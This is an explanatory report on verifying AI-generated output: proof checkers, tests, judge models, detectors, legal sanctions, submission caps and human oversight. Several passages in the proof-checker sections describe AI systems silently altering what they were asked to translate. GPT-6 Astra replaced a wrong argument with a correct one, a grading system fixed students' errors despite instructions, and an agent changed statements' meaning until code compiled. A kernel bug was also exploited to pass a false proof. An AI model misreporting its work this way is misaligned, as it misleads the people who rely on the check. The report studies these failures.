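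Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan Media Project, told Rogelberg that voters may be tempted to conclude "I'm not going to believe anything". Warnings about deepfakes could add to this distrust by making every denial sound more reasonable. NHPR reports that 61% of Americans were concerned that deepfakes had affected the midterms, far more than the evidence justifies.

Suspicion can also fall on honest writers. Visokay and colleagues describe how the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review in October 2026, after a journalist reported that a detector had flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated. The author denies using AI, and the matter was still unresolved at the time of their paper. A detector can flag a text in seconds, but the writer may have only old drafts and notes to disprove the suspicion.

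Independent witnesses are the best defence against a false denial. Trump's claim about the Detroit crowd was quickly disproved because thousands of people had been there and many had taken their own pictures. A recording of two people in a private office has no independent witnesses and is also much easier to fake.

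## Using machines to check machine output

In the VEX-Bench tests, checking a false article by machine cost about twelve times as much as writing it. Whether checking can become as cheap as generating depends on what is being checked. A program can instantly confirm that 83 × 97 is 8,051, but no program can confirm with the same certainty that a two-page summary leaves out nothing important. The table lists the main methods, starting with the one that gives the strongest guarantee.

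| Method | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | A formal statement follows from its definitions and axioms | Whether the statement is the one people meant |
| Tests | A program gives the expected results on the chosen inputs | Other inputs, and whether the expected results are right |
| Source lookup | A cited work exists | Whether the work supports the claim |
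| Fact-checking agent | The agent found text that seemed to support the claim | Whether the text is true and the agent understood it |
| Judging model | Another model rated the answer as right | Whether the answer is right |

### How a proof checker works

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Suppose someone wants to prove that the sum of two even numbers is always even. The formal statement is that if a = 2m and b = 2n for whole numbers m and n, there is a whole number k for which a + b = 2k. The proof has to supply k. If a model proposes k = m + n, Lean can derive 2m + 2n = 2(m + n) from the rules of arithmetic and accepts the proof. If the model proposes k = m × n, the derivation fails, even if its explanation is convincing.

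A small part of Lean, the kernel, does this checking. Most authors also use larger helper programs that fill in routine steps. According to Lean's reference manual, every helper has to produce a complete proof for the kernel to check, so a bug in a helper can't make a false theorem pass. The same is true of a mistake by a language model that writes the proof. Someone still has to confirm that the proof adds no axioms of its own and doesn't contain "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing step.

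The kernel can have bugs too. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a supposed AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about sequences of whole numbers. The forum user skybrian quotes the developers' account in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The disproof exploited a kernel bug. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it, and the developers released a fix within an hour.

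Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and Hindustan Times points out that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. An independent checker called nanoda, for example, did not have this bug. But according to Lean's release notes, Kumar showed how a single proof could exploit both this bug and an unrelated one in nanoda. Independent kernels therefore protect well against accidents, but less well against a person or AI system that looks for a bug in each.

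A proof checker lets people check far more than they could read, as long as they agree on the statement being proved. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that dozens of Claude agents wrote a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. Kevin Buzzard, who has led a community effort to formalise the same theorem since 2024, compiled the code himself, and nobody had to read all of it. The theorem is a favourable case because its statement is one sentence about whole numbers.

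### Whether the formal statement is the right one

Most statements are harder to translate. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." (A closed interval, such as the numbers from 0 to 1, is compact.) One plausible Lean version omits the condition that the set is not empty. That version is false because an empty set has no point where a maximum could occur, so attempts to prove it would fail and somebody would probably notice. Adding a condition that nothing can satisfy is more dangerous, because it makes the statement trivially true, and Lean will accept a proof that has no bearing on the original problem.

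In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured how often translations into Lean go wrong, using 227 statements from university textbooks. An agent built on GPT-5.2 produced code that Lean accepted as well-formed for 198 of them. Two AI judges rejected 67 of those translations as unfaithful, and human reviewers confirmed 54 of those rejections. At least 27% of the accepted code therefore expressed something other than the textbook's statement. This happened partly because the agent kept revising its code until Lean accepted it, and some revisions changed the meaning.

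Newer models do much better. GPT-5.2, as judge, rejected 54 translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but a further review found real errors in only 4. Claude Opus 5.5 was also one of the reviewers, so this result calls for some caution, although Lean proved that nine pairs of translations with different grades were equivalent.

People can keep control of the statement to be proved by writing it themselves. Lean's manual describes a tool that checks whether a submitted proof establishes exactly the statement in a trusted file. The manual adds that this check is meaningful only if the trusted statement is correct, so a mathematician still has to read the statement and the definitions behind it. That is usually a small fraction of the work of reading the proof.

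A formal proof also doesn't show that the written argument beside it is sound. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a deliberately wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. It factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative at x = 0. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to put this argument into Lean, it instead used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. The theorem is true, but anyone who took the Lean proof as confirmation of the written argument would be misled.

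Bastounis and colleagues found a subtler mismatch in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. One estimate in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest estimate in the code requires five, which makes it weaker. They claim only that Lean has not confirmed the paper's estimate, not that the estimate is false.

Silent repairs matter most when the purpose is to find mistakes. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that checks students' proofs by translating each step into Lean. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps (about 2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect ones (about 19%). In 12 cases the system corrected a student's small slip, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes, because the code would not compile otherwise. It did this despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning even when the student was wrong.

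Proof checkers can also verify software. *Lean* (de Moura, 2026), a set of slides by the language's creator, describes an AI system that converted the compression library zlib from C into Lean and proved the result correct for every possible input. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) applies AI provers to cryptographic code already in use. Both translate the code into Lean, so the proof covers the original program only if the Lean version behaves the same way. A proof also covers only the properties in its specification. It might establish that decompressing a file restores the original without showing how much memory a malicious file could use.

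### Why tests miss more of a strong model's errors

Tests cover only the inputs someone chose, and stronger models' mistakes seem more likely to involve other inputs. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) compared 17 models on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks. Among programs that failed a larger set of tests, the share that had passed the original tests rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. A stronger model's program may fail only on an unusual input, such as an empty list, rather than on the first one tested. The pattern also appeared on two other sets of tasks, though Vicuna-7B and GPT-4o are both old models.

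A program that passes its tests can still be more likely to be correct if it came from the stronger model. Suppose, with invented error rates, that the weak model gets 90 programs out of 100 wrong and the strong one gets 15 wrong. At the measured rates, about 1.4 of the weak model's wrong programs would pass, and 4.7 of the strong model's. But only 11.4 of the weak model's programs pass in total, so 12% of its passing programs are wrong, compared with about 5% of the strong model's. A team that merges every passing program would merge more faulty programs after switching to the stronger model, but also far more working ones.

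Checkers that give a score instead of a pass or fail are easier to adjust. Iyengar examined 19 programs that score answers to maths problems. With a fixed pass mark, 16 of them let through a larger share of a stronger model's wrong answers than of a weaker one's. After Iyengar reset the pass mark for each model so that 90% of its right answers passed, only 9 of the 19 still did this, as one would expect by chance. Anyone who changes the model that writes the answers should therefore reset the checker's pass mark. A set of tests has no pass mark, so the remedy there is more tests.

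### Looking up sources

A citation checker extracts a title from a reference, searches databases for it and compares the results. This takes very few resources and would probably have flagged the invented article by Marsh and Okonkwo. Sakai and colleagues found that false alarms are the main difficulty. People therefore still have to settle the doubtful cases. A match doesn't prove that a work exists either, because some databases now list invented works that other papers have cited.

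Finding a source doesn't show that it supports the claim, as in the earlier example of the survey on late inspections. If authors have to supply the exact sentence they rely on, a program can confirm that those words appear in the source. Whether the sentence supports the claim is a matter of judgement, but a person can often decide in a minute without reading the whole source.

A fact-checking agent searches for evidence, reads it and gives its own verdict. It can cite sources that don't support its claims, as the research tools tested by Du and colleagues did in up to 22% of their citations. An agent that approves an article when most of its claims are true would also approve many of VEX-Bench's rewritten articles, which are misleading even though most of their claims are true. It would do better to reject an article if it makes even one false claim about its main point, but then it has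 to identify the main point.

Agents can also adopt evidence they can recognise as wrong. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) ran over ten million trials on twelve models. On one type of logic problem, models judged a proposed answer wrong when asked about it separately, but used it in 93% to 100% of cases when it was presented as outside evidence. One sensible precaution is to ask for a verdict on each source in a separate step, then have ordinary software remove the rejected sources before the agent writes its conclusion.

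### Judging models and shared errors

A developer can also ask a second model whether the first one's answer is right, and add more judges to catch what the second one misses. How much the extra judges help depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose that three judges each miss 20% of errors, and that an answer passes only if all three accept it. If their misses are independent, they all miss

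0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of errors.

Now suppose that half of each judge's misses are common to all three. Those errors, 10% of the total, get past every judge. Each judge misses one in nine of the remaining 90%, so the total is

10% + 90% × (1/9)³ ≈ 10.1%.

Adding a hundred more judges that miss the same errors could not bring this below 10%. It would also cause more correct answers to be rejected. If each judge independently rejects 5% of correct answers, at least one of three judges will reject about 14% of them.

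Real AI judges share many errors. Iyengar analysed verdicts by eight older judges on 11,015 wrong answers to maths problems. A judge picked at random accepted about 51% of them. If the judges had erred independently at that rate, six or more would have accepted the same wrong answer about 15% of the time, but this happened a third of the time. Using the majority of nine verdicts rather than one hardly changed the share of problems solved. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, it raised the share by 1.2 to 4.8 percentage points, because most judges there tended to recognise a wrong answer and so outvoted those that didn't.

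Kawada and Kellis's results suggest one reason for shared errors. Models were more easily persuaded by a wrong answer they were already likely to give themselves. A judge with the same training data as the writer may therefore be least reliable on the writer's most typical mistakes. Using a model from another company may help, but Zhang and colleagues caution that agreement between two such judges is still not independent confirmation. It is better to give the judge something the writer didn't have, such as the engineers' table or a program that recounts the bridges.

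### Detectors of machine-written text

Detectors estimate whether a model wrote a text, not whether the text is accurate. Their false-positive rates can be very low under good conditions, such as 0.12% for He and Govindan's method on whole websites. But that method missed every test site made with the updated Wix tool, so a low false-positive rate is a poor guide to how much new machine-written text a detector will miss.

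When few writers have used a model, a large share of those flagged by even a good detector may be innocent. Suppose a detector catches 90% of machine-written texts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. If 20 of a writing prize's 1,000 entries are machine-written, it flags 18 of those and about 10 human ones, so more than a third of the accused writers are innocent. If 300 entries are machine-written, it flags 270 of those and 7 human ones, so under 3% of the accused are innocent. The detector's advertised error rate is the same in both cases, so the organisers can't judge from it alone how likely a particular accusation is to be right.

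Even a perfect detector of machine-written text wouldn't separate true from false. It would flag all sixty of the ministry's footnotes, of which fifty-eight are correct, and pass an invented quotation that a person typed. Detection helps when authorship itself matters, as in a writing prize. It can also help an editor choose what to check first, if machine-written submissions to that publication have contained more errors than others.

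### Combining cheap and costly checks

Organisations can use a cheap checker for the clear cases and keep people for the doubtful ones. Suppose the checker gives each footnote a probability p of being correct, and a person can settle the question for $20. Accepting a false footnote costs $1,000, and deleting a correct one costs $100. The expected cost of each choice is:

accept: (1 − p) × $1,000
reject: p × $100
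ask a person: $20

Accepting is cheapest when p is above 98%, rejecting is cheapest when it is below 20%, and a person should check everything in between. If a false footnote cost $10,000, the threshold for accepting would rise to 99.8% and people would have more to check.

Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues prove in *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (February 2026) that a rule with two thresholds is always among the best available if the checker's probabilities are accurate. Accurate probabilities aren't enough to make the checker useful, though. If 90% of footnotes are correct, a checker that gives every footnote a score of 90% is accurate on average, but every footnote still goes to a person. The checker saves people work when it gives scores near 0% or 100%.

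They tested the approach on small Sudoku puzzles, which a language model filled in one digit at a time. With the lightweight checker alone, the model solved 33.6% of the puzzles. With a resource-intensive, always correct check on every digit, it solved 44.2% and needed 5.32 such checks per puzzle. The combined method solved 43.1% with 2.87 of these checks per puzzle, 46% fewer. On the hardest maths problems, where the lightweight checker was less decisive, the combined method reduced the resource-intensive checks from 2.8 to 2 per problem, but accuracy fell from 63.5% to 60%.

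The method also sends a small random share of the confident cases to the costly check. Otherwise, nobody would notice if the cheap checker started accepting wrong answers with high confidence. The error limits hold on average over all cases, so the checker could still do badly on one subject. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026) addresses part of this problem by choosing among several cheap checkers as the questions change, and reports better accuracy at lower cost than using any one of them alone.

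In August, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026, *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*) measured what happens when people rely on a cheap checker's figures. They had small, older models answer maths problems and used GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model, to check the answers. As the answering model grew from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, the share of its wrong answers that the checker accepted rose from 12% to 55%. They then repeatedly retrained one answering model on corrections to the answers the checker had rejected. This made the model worse. The error rate calculated from the checker's verdicts stayed near 3% throughout, while the model's true error rate ranged from 14% to 32%.

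That was a single training run, but the gap is too large to be chance. Someone with the correct solutions could easily have discovered it by checking a random sample of 100 answers. They would have found about 14 errors or more, rather than the 3 expected from the checker's figures.

A stronger checker missed only about 5% of wrong answers on harder problems, but it rejected 46% of all answers, which then went to an expensive model. Rajput and colleagues conclude that this cancels the savings, which is a stronger claim than their figures support. The original answers were wrong 39% of the time, so about 37 of every 46 rejections were justified, and most of the expense came from using an answering model that was too weak for the problems.

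### What an imperfect checker adds

A machine checker can be much less reliable than a person and still increase checking capacity. In the earlier example, the ministry received 300 briefings a month, 30 of them false, and its staff could check 75 with a 90% chance of spotting a false one. About 23 false briefings got through. Suppose a judging model now reads all 300, flags 60% of the false ones and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. The staff first check these 45 flagged briefings, 18 false and 27 sound, then use their other 30 checks on a random sample of the 255 the model accepted. About 12.5 false briefings now get through, even though the model misses 40% of the false briefings it reads, four times the staff's rate.

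These figures depend on the 60% catch rate, which the ministry has to measure itself. Its only evidence about what the model misses is the 30 random checks, which would find about one false briefing a month. It could take years to tell a model that catches 60% of false briefings from one that catches 50%, and the ministry might replace the model several times before then. Practice briefings with known errors would give an answer sooner, if the planted errors resemble the real ones. Lean's users don't face this problem with each new proof, because the kernel applies the same rules to all of them. Nobody has written such rules for a summary that might omit the uninspected third of a bridge network, so people have to keep checking the model that checks the summaries.

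## Rules that make the producer pay for checking

Someone who submits unchecked text saves the time that checking would have taken, while the reader, the opponent or the public bears most of the loss if the text is wrong. In the earlier formula, a check pays when the share of false items (f), the catch rate (d) and the loss from each false item (L) multiply to more than the cost of the check (c). A producer who bears only a share s of the loss has a reason to check only when

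s × f × d × L > c

In the earlier footnote example, a $20 check saves $90 overall, so the producer has to bear at least 22% of the loss before checking saves the producer money.

The loss can also fall on people who had nothing to do with the original document. The judge in *Mata v. Avianca* attached one of ChatGPT's invented decisions to the 2023 ruling. According to UNC Law Library, the two main American legal databases, Lexis and Westlaw, at first loaded it as a real case. By June 2026, Lexis had put warnings on 889 decisions that discuss suspected fabrications, and Westlaw had put them on 797.

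### Sanctions in court

American courts can order a lawyer who cites invented decisions to pay the other side's costs. In March 2026, Judge Terry Moorer ordered one lawyer to pay $55,597 in *Heimkes v. Fairhope Motorcoach Resort*, an Alabama case against a condominium owners' association. The sum covered 218.9 hours that the association's lawyers and paralegals had spent on the lawyer's false citations and misstatements of law. Moorer found the hours reasonable partly because the court had spent a similar amount of time on the same problem. The Volokh Conspiracy's *$55K Sanctions Related in Part to AI-Hallucination-Filled Court Filings* (2026) reprints much of the order.

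Nobody reimbursed the court for its time. If that time was also worth an average of $254 an hour, the misstatements cost about $111,000 in total, and the lawyer paid half. Moorer also ordered the lawyer to file a copy of the opinion in every case the lawyer worked on for the next year, and recommended that the state bar find the lawyer incompetent. The judge described bad conduct throughout the case, so the order is a poor guide to what one invented citation usually costs.

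Some sanctions fall on the client. In a New York trademark case, a defence lawyer's brief cited 60 cases, of which 14 did not exist. The lawyer had run the brief through three rounds of AI review without personally checking the citations, then filed two more documents with invented cases after the court raised the problem. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) reports that Judge Katherine Failla entered a default judgment, so the client lost the case, and later ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59. Such judgments give clients a strong reason to ask how their lawyers check citations, but they are harsh on a client who cannot tell a real case from an invented one.

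### Whether sanctions deter

Suppose, with hypothetical numbers, that checking a brief costs $200 of a lawyer's time, that half of unchecked briefs contain an invented case, and that somebody notices a third of those. If the penalty is $1,000, the expected loss from not checking is $167, so skipping the check is cheaper. If the penalty is $55,597, the expected loss is about $9,300. But heavy penalties do little to deter people who see little risk. A lawyer who thinks that only one unchecked brief in 1,000 contains an invented case would put the expected loss at $19, even with the larger penalty.

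Most penalties are also far smaller. Legal Reader reports an analysis that put recorded monetary sanctions at just over $1.15 million, and counts 1,100 American cases in 2025 and the first half of 2026. If the two figures cover roughly the same cases, the average is about $1,000 per case. Similar errors have led to penalties ranging from a warning to a suspension.

In July 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama called the usual reprimands and modest fines "insufficient deterrents" and said they have little effect when a client learns of the misconduct and keeps the lawyer anyway, as an Alabama state agency had done. Tougher orders followed, but the number of cases kept growing for at least several months. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* counts 367 federal cases in 2025 and more than 220 in the first quarter of 2026.

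New entries in Charlotin's worldwide database fell later in 2026, after some of the largest awards, but Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools. The totals also depend on how many people use AI to write filings and how hard courts look for errors, so they can't show how many cases there would have been without sanctions. Comparing courts that impose different penalties would be a better test of whether sanctions work. Bloomberg Government's *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting* argues that the judiciary should publish totals for the sanctions it imposes, because otherwise nobody can tell whether larger sanctions work.

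Sanctions are probably least effective against people without a lawyer, who account for most of the American cases. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) points out that they often don't know AI can invent cases, and many presumably couldn't pay a large award. But some offenders do know, such as the plaintiff in a New York case described in National Law Review's *Three Strikes and You're Out*. After receiving a financial penalty and an order restricting further filings, the plaintiff cited invented cases in more motions and in a response to a request for further sanctions.

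### Certification rules

A certification rule makes whoever signs a document vouch for specific facts in it. Several local courts in Florida had required filers to disclose their use of AI and certify that their filings were accurate. The Supreme Court of Florida replaced these requirements with a single rule in *In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026). Since 15 June, anyone who signs a filing, including people without a lawyer, represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". A judge can respond to a breach with anything from a reprimand to dismissal of the case, after giving the signer a chance to be heard.

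The same rule has long required signers to represent that, "to the best of the signer's knowledge, information, and belief", there are good grounds for a document. The new clause has no such qualification, so the signer bears the risk of not checking. If the clause is read literally, a signer who honestly believed ChatGPT has still made a false representation, although the judge can choose not to punish it.

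The rule also applies no matter how the error arose. A lawyer who copies a false citation from a colleague breaches it, while one who uses a model and checks every case does not. Florida's local courts may no longer require disclosure of AI use.

"Accurately cited" leaves some doubt about a real case that a brief describes wrongly. A Texas proposal described in *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) would be clearer, since signers would vouch for quotations and holdings as well as citations. (A holding is what a court actually decided.)

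There is no good evidence yet on whether certification reduces false citations. Lawyers were already forbidden to cite invented law, so for them the new wording may do little more than make a breach easier to prove. It could help people without a lawyer more, if courts put the requirement on their forms in plain language, along with where to look up a case. Comparing the rate of false citations in random samples of Florida filings from before and after June would be a better test than counting sanctions.

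### Limits on how much people submit

Conferences and preprint servers can't easily make authors pay for reviewers' time, so several have limited how much each person may submit. Boboris (2026) explains in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that AI has removed the practical limit on how fast anyone could produce independent papers, which arXiv's volunteer moderators used to rely on. Monthly submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, when they generated almost 9,000 support tickets. On 1 October arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month. TheHigherGeometer (2026), on the social network Mathstodon, quotes the rule and notes that rejected papers count towards the limit, so an author can't keep submitting weak papers until one is accepted.

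STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, limits each author to five submissions for 2027. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and both authors and reviewers may use language models if they disclose it. In *Explaining the New Policies*, the organisers write that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them.

ICLR, the machine-learning conference, allows each author to submit up to 20 papers, but only one that has no author qualified to review for the conference. The second limit ties the use of reviewers' time to the ability to review in return.

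| Venue | Limit | Submissions before | Submissions after |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Two a month per submitter | 40,363 in September 2026 | 42,152 in October 2026 |
| STOC 2027 | Five per author | About 800 in each of the two previous editions | 1,665 |
| ICLR 2027 | 20 per author, and one with no qualified reviewer among the authors | 20,000 in the previous edition | 60,000 |

Submissions rose at all three. arXiv's October figure, from Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), was a record. The limits may still have slowed the growth. STOC's organisers had expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, or perhaps many more without new rules, and its public list shows slightly more than 1,600.

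One venue's rule can also add to another's workload. STOC's call for papers required authors to submit every paper to arXiv before its 2 November deadline. arXiv received 1,789 more papers in October than in September. STOC's 1,665 papers could account for a good part of that increase, although some authors will have posted theirs before October or on 1 or 2 November.

The limits probably have little effect because few people reach them. ICLR reports that fewer than 0.2% of its authors submitted more than 20 papers in the previous year. About 20% of that year's submissions had no qualified reviewer among the authors, and about 40% of those came from authors with more than one such paper, so the one-paper limit would have affected about 8% of submissions and removed only some of them. A limit per person can't stop growth that comes from many more people each submitting one or two papers.

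Authors can also get around the limits. arXiv's limit applies to whoever submits the paper, and telescoper (2026) points out on an astronomy blog that large collaborations can therefore have their members take turns submitting. ICLR acknowledges that its rule tempts qualified reviewers to sell or give their names to papers they did not work on.

A limit also applies to good and bad papers alike. ICLR rejected a quarter of the papers that had no author qualified to review before they reached full review, and it accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on its reviewing committee. But it describes many of the papers without a qualified author as excellent, so its one-paper rule will delay some good work by newcomers.

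STOC's video requirement better targets papers that their authors don't understand. Each submission needs a 20- to 30-minute recording in which an author explains the work. Someone who understands the proof can probably prepare the recording in a day, but someone who had a model write the proof would first have to learn it. If the committee's 99 members divided up all 1,665 videos, each would have about six to eight hours of video to watch. However, they only need to watch a video when they have doubts about the paper. An author could still read a model's script aloud, so a few minutes of live questions would be a stronger test.

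arXiv also punishes carelessness directly. CERN Courier (2026) reports that an author can lose access for a year over "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", such as references to papers that don't exist or a leftover instruction to fill in the real numbers from an experiment. arXiv typically holds all the co-authors responsible. Looking up one's references takes far less effort than waiting out a year's suspension, so the rule gives authors a strong reason to check, provided they expect arXiv to notice.

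That is doubtful. Research-integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) welcomed the policy but warned that it may be impossible to enforce at scale. arXiv's scientific director told CERN Courier that detection tools also go out of date quickly, because AI tools change and authors react to arXiv's measures. An author who deletes the leftover instruction and fixes the references can still submit a worthless paper.

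### What disclosure and provenance tell a reader

Disclosing AI use takes almost no effort, but readers learn little from it once most people use AI. Suppose 80 of 100 writers used a language model for their reports, and 20 of those 80 never checked its output. If all 80 disclose their AI use, a reader who sees the disclosure can raise their estimate of the chance that a report contains unchecked output only from 20% to 25%, because the 60 writers who checked made the same disclosure as the 20 who didn't.

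Labelling can also penalise honesty. If readers distrust every labelled report, a careful writer loses credibility by disclosing AI use, while a careless one can avoid that loss by keeping quiet. STOC suggests that every paper include a paragraph on AI use, even if there was none, which should reduce the label's stigma. Readers would learn more from a statement of what the writer checked and against which source, especially if a false statement carried a penalty.

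The European Union's AI Act requires disclosure when someone publishes machine-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest. It exempts text that has undergone human review or editorial control and for which someone holds editorial responsibility. The exemption is sensible for a newspaper that edits carefully, but it doesn't specify how thorough the review has to be, so a publisher could avoid disclosure by having someone skim the text.

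Provenance standards specify how to record where a file came from. Under C2PA, the best-known one, a camera or editing program attaches a signed record of how it made or changed the file. If someone then alters the file without updating the record, the signature no longer matches. The record can help show that a photograph came from a particular camera, but not that the scene was genuine. A missing record doesn't prove much either, because many programs don't create one and websites often remove it. Provenance is even less useful for text, because copying a paragraph into an email doesn't copy the record.

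### Refunds, warranties and spot checks

A refund clause makes a supplier bear part of the loss, but the refund is based on the fee, not the harm. Deloitte returned about 22% of its Australian fee. Suppose the transport ministry had paid a consultancy $50,000 for the bridge report, and budgeting for 140 repairs instead of 410 led to $10 million in extra costs. Even a full refund would cover only 0.5% of the loss. A warranty that made the consultancy liable for the loss would give it a much stronger reason to check, but few suppliers would accept unlimited liability, and those that did would charge more.

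Refunds and warranties also apply only after somebody finds the error, and outsiders found the errors in all six of the earlier cases. A contract can instead let the client check a random sample before paying. If the ministry picks 20 of the 60 footnotes, two of which are false, the chance of finding at least one false footnote is

1 − (40 × 39) ÷ (60 × 59) ≈ 56%

At $20 each, those checks cost the ministry $400. If the contract lets the ministry refuse the whole $50,000 fee when it finds a nonexistent source, a consultancy that delivers those two false footnotes can expect to lose about $28,000. Checking all 60 footnotes would cost the consultancy $1,200. The ministry can therefore get the consultancy to check them all while checking only a third itself. The contract would need to allow for honest slips, such as a wrong page number, or suppliers would raise their prices to cover the risk.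 Sampling footnotes also doesn't detect omissions, such as the uninspected third of the bridges.

### Required human oversight

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include many used in hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

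Awareness alone is a weak remedy, since explaining the errors to people in Skitka's simulator did not reduce their omissions. Article 14 goes further for some systems that identify people from a distance, such as by their faces. It generally requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. The separation matters because a second crew member helped little in Skitka's follow-up.

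Article 14 doesn't apply yet, so there is no evidence on whether it works. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most of these uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Much of the text in the earlier cases, such as consultancy reports and policy drafts, would probably fall outside these duties anyway.

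A more basic objection is that the human overseer may be there mainly to take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. An employer can assign one person to approve hundreds of decisions a day, then point to that person's signature when one goes wrong. The acting chairman of the humanities endowment was in a similar position. The termination letters went out under his name, although he had no power to spare any grants. In such cases, requiring human review can make things worse, because the signature reassures everyone else.

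The objection is strong against rules that only require a signature, but an organisation can test whether its reviewers catch mistakes. The simplest test is to compare the workload with the time available. If a ministry receives 300 briefings a month and a proper check takes half an hour, it needs 150 hours of reviewers' time. If it provides 20 hours, each briefing gets four minutes, which is too little for a proper check however well trained the reviewers are.

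Planted errors measure how much reviewers catch. Airport security systems similarly add images of weapons to X-rays of ordinary bags. If the ministry plants 20 false figures in its briefings and its reviewers catch 12, the estimated catch rate is 60%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from 36% to 81%. With 100 planted errors and 60 catches, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%. Someone has to keep a list of the planted errors and remove them all before anyone acts on the briefing. The planted errors should also include omissions, or the test will overstate how much reviewers catch.

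An organisation can also have a second person recheck a random sample of approved items without seeing the first reviewer's notes. This finds real errors that the first reviewer missed, which planting errors can't do. Approval records offer a quicker warning sign. If 10% of briefings are false and a reviewer catches 90% of those, the chance of approving 100 in a row is less than one in 10,000. A reviewer who has approved 100 in a row almost certainly isn't checking properly, unless the briefings are much better than the ministry thinks.

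If the tests show that reviewers had four minutes for a half-hour job, most of the responsibility belongs to whoever set the workload. Courts can divide a penalty to reflect this. UIC Law Library reports that in December 2025 an Illinois court ordered one lawyer to pay $10,000 and the law firm to pay $49,500 over a brief for the Chicago Housing Authority that misrepresented the law 14 times.
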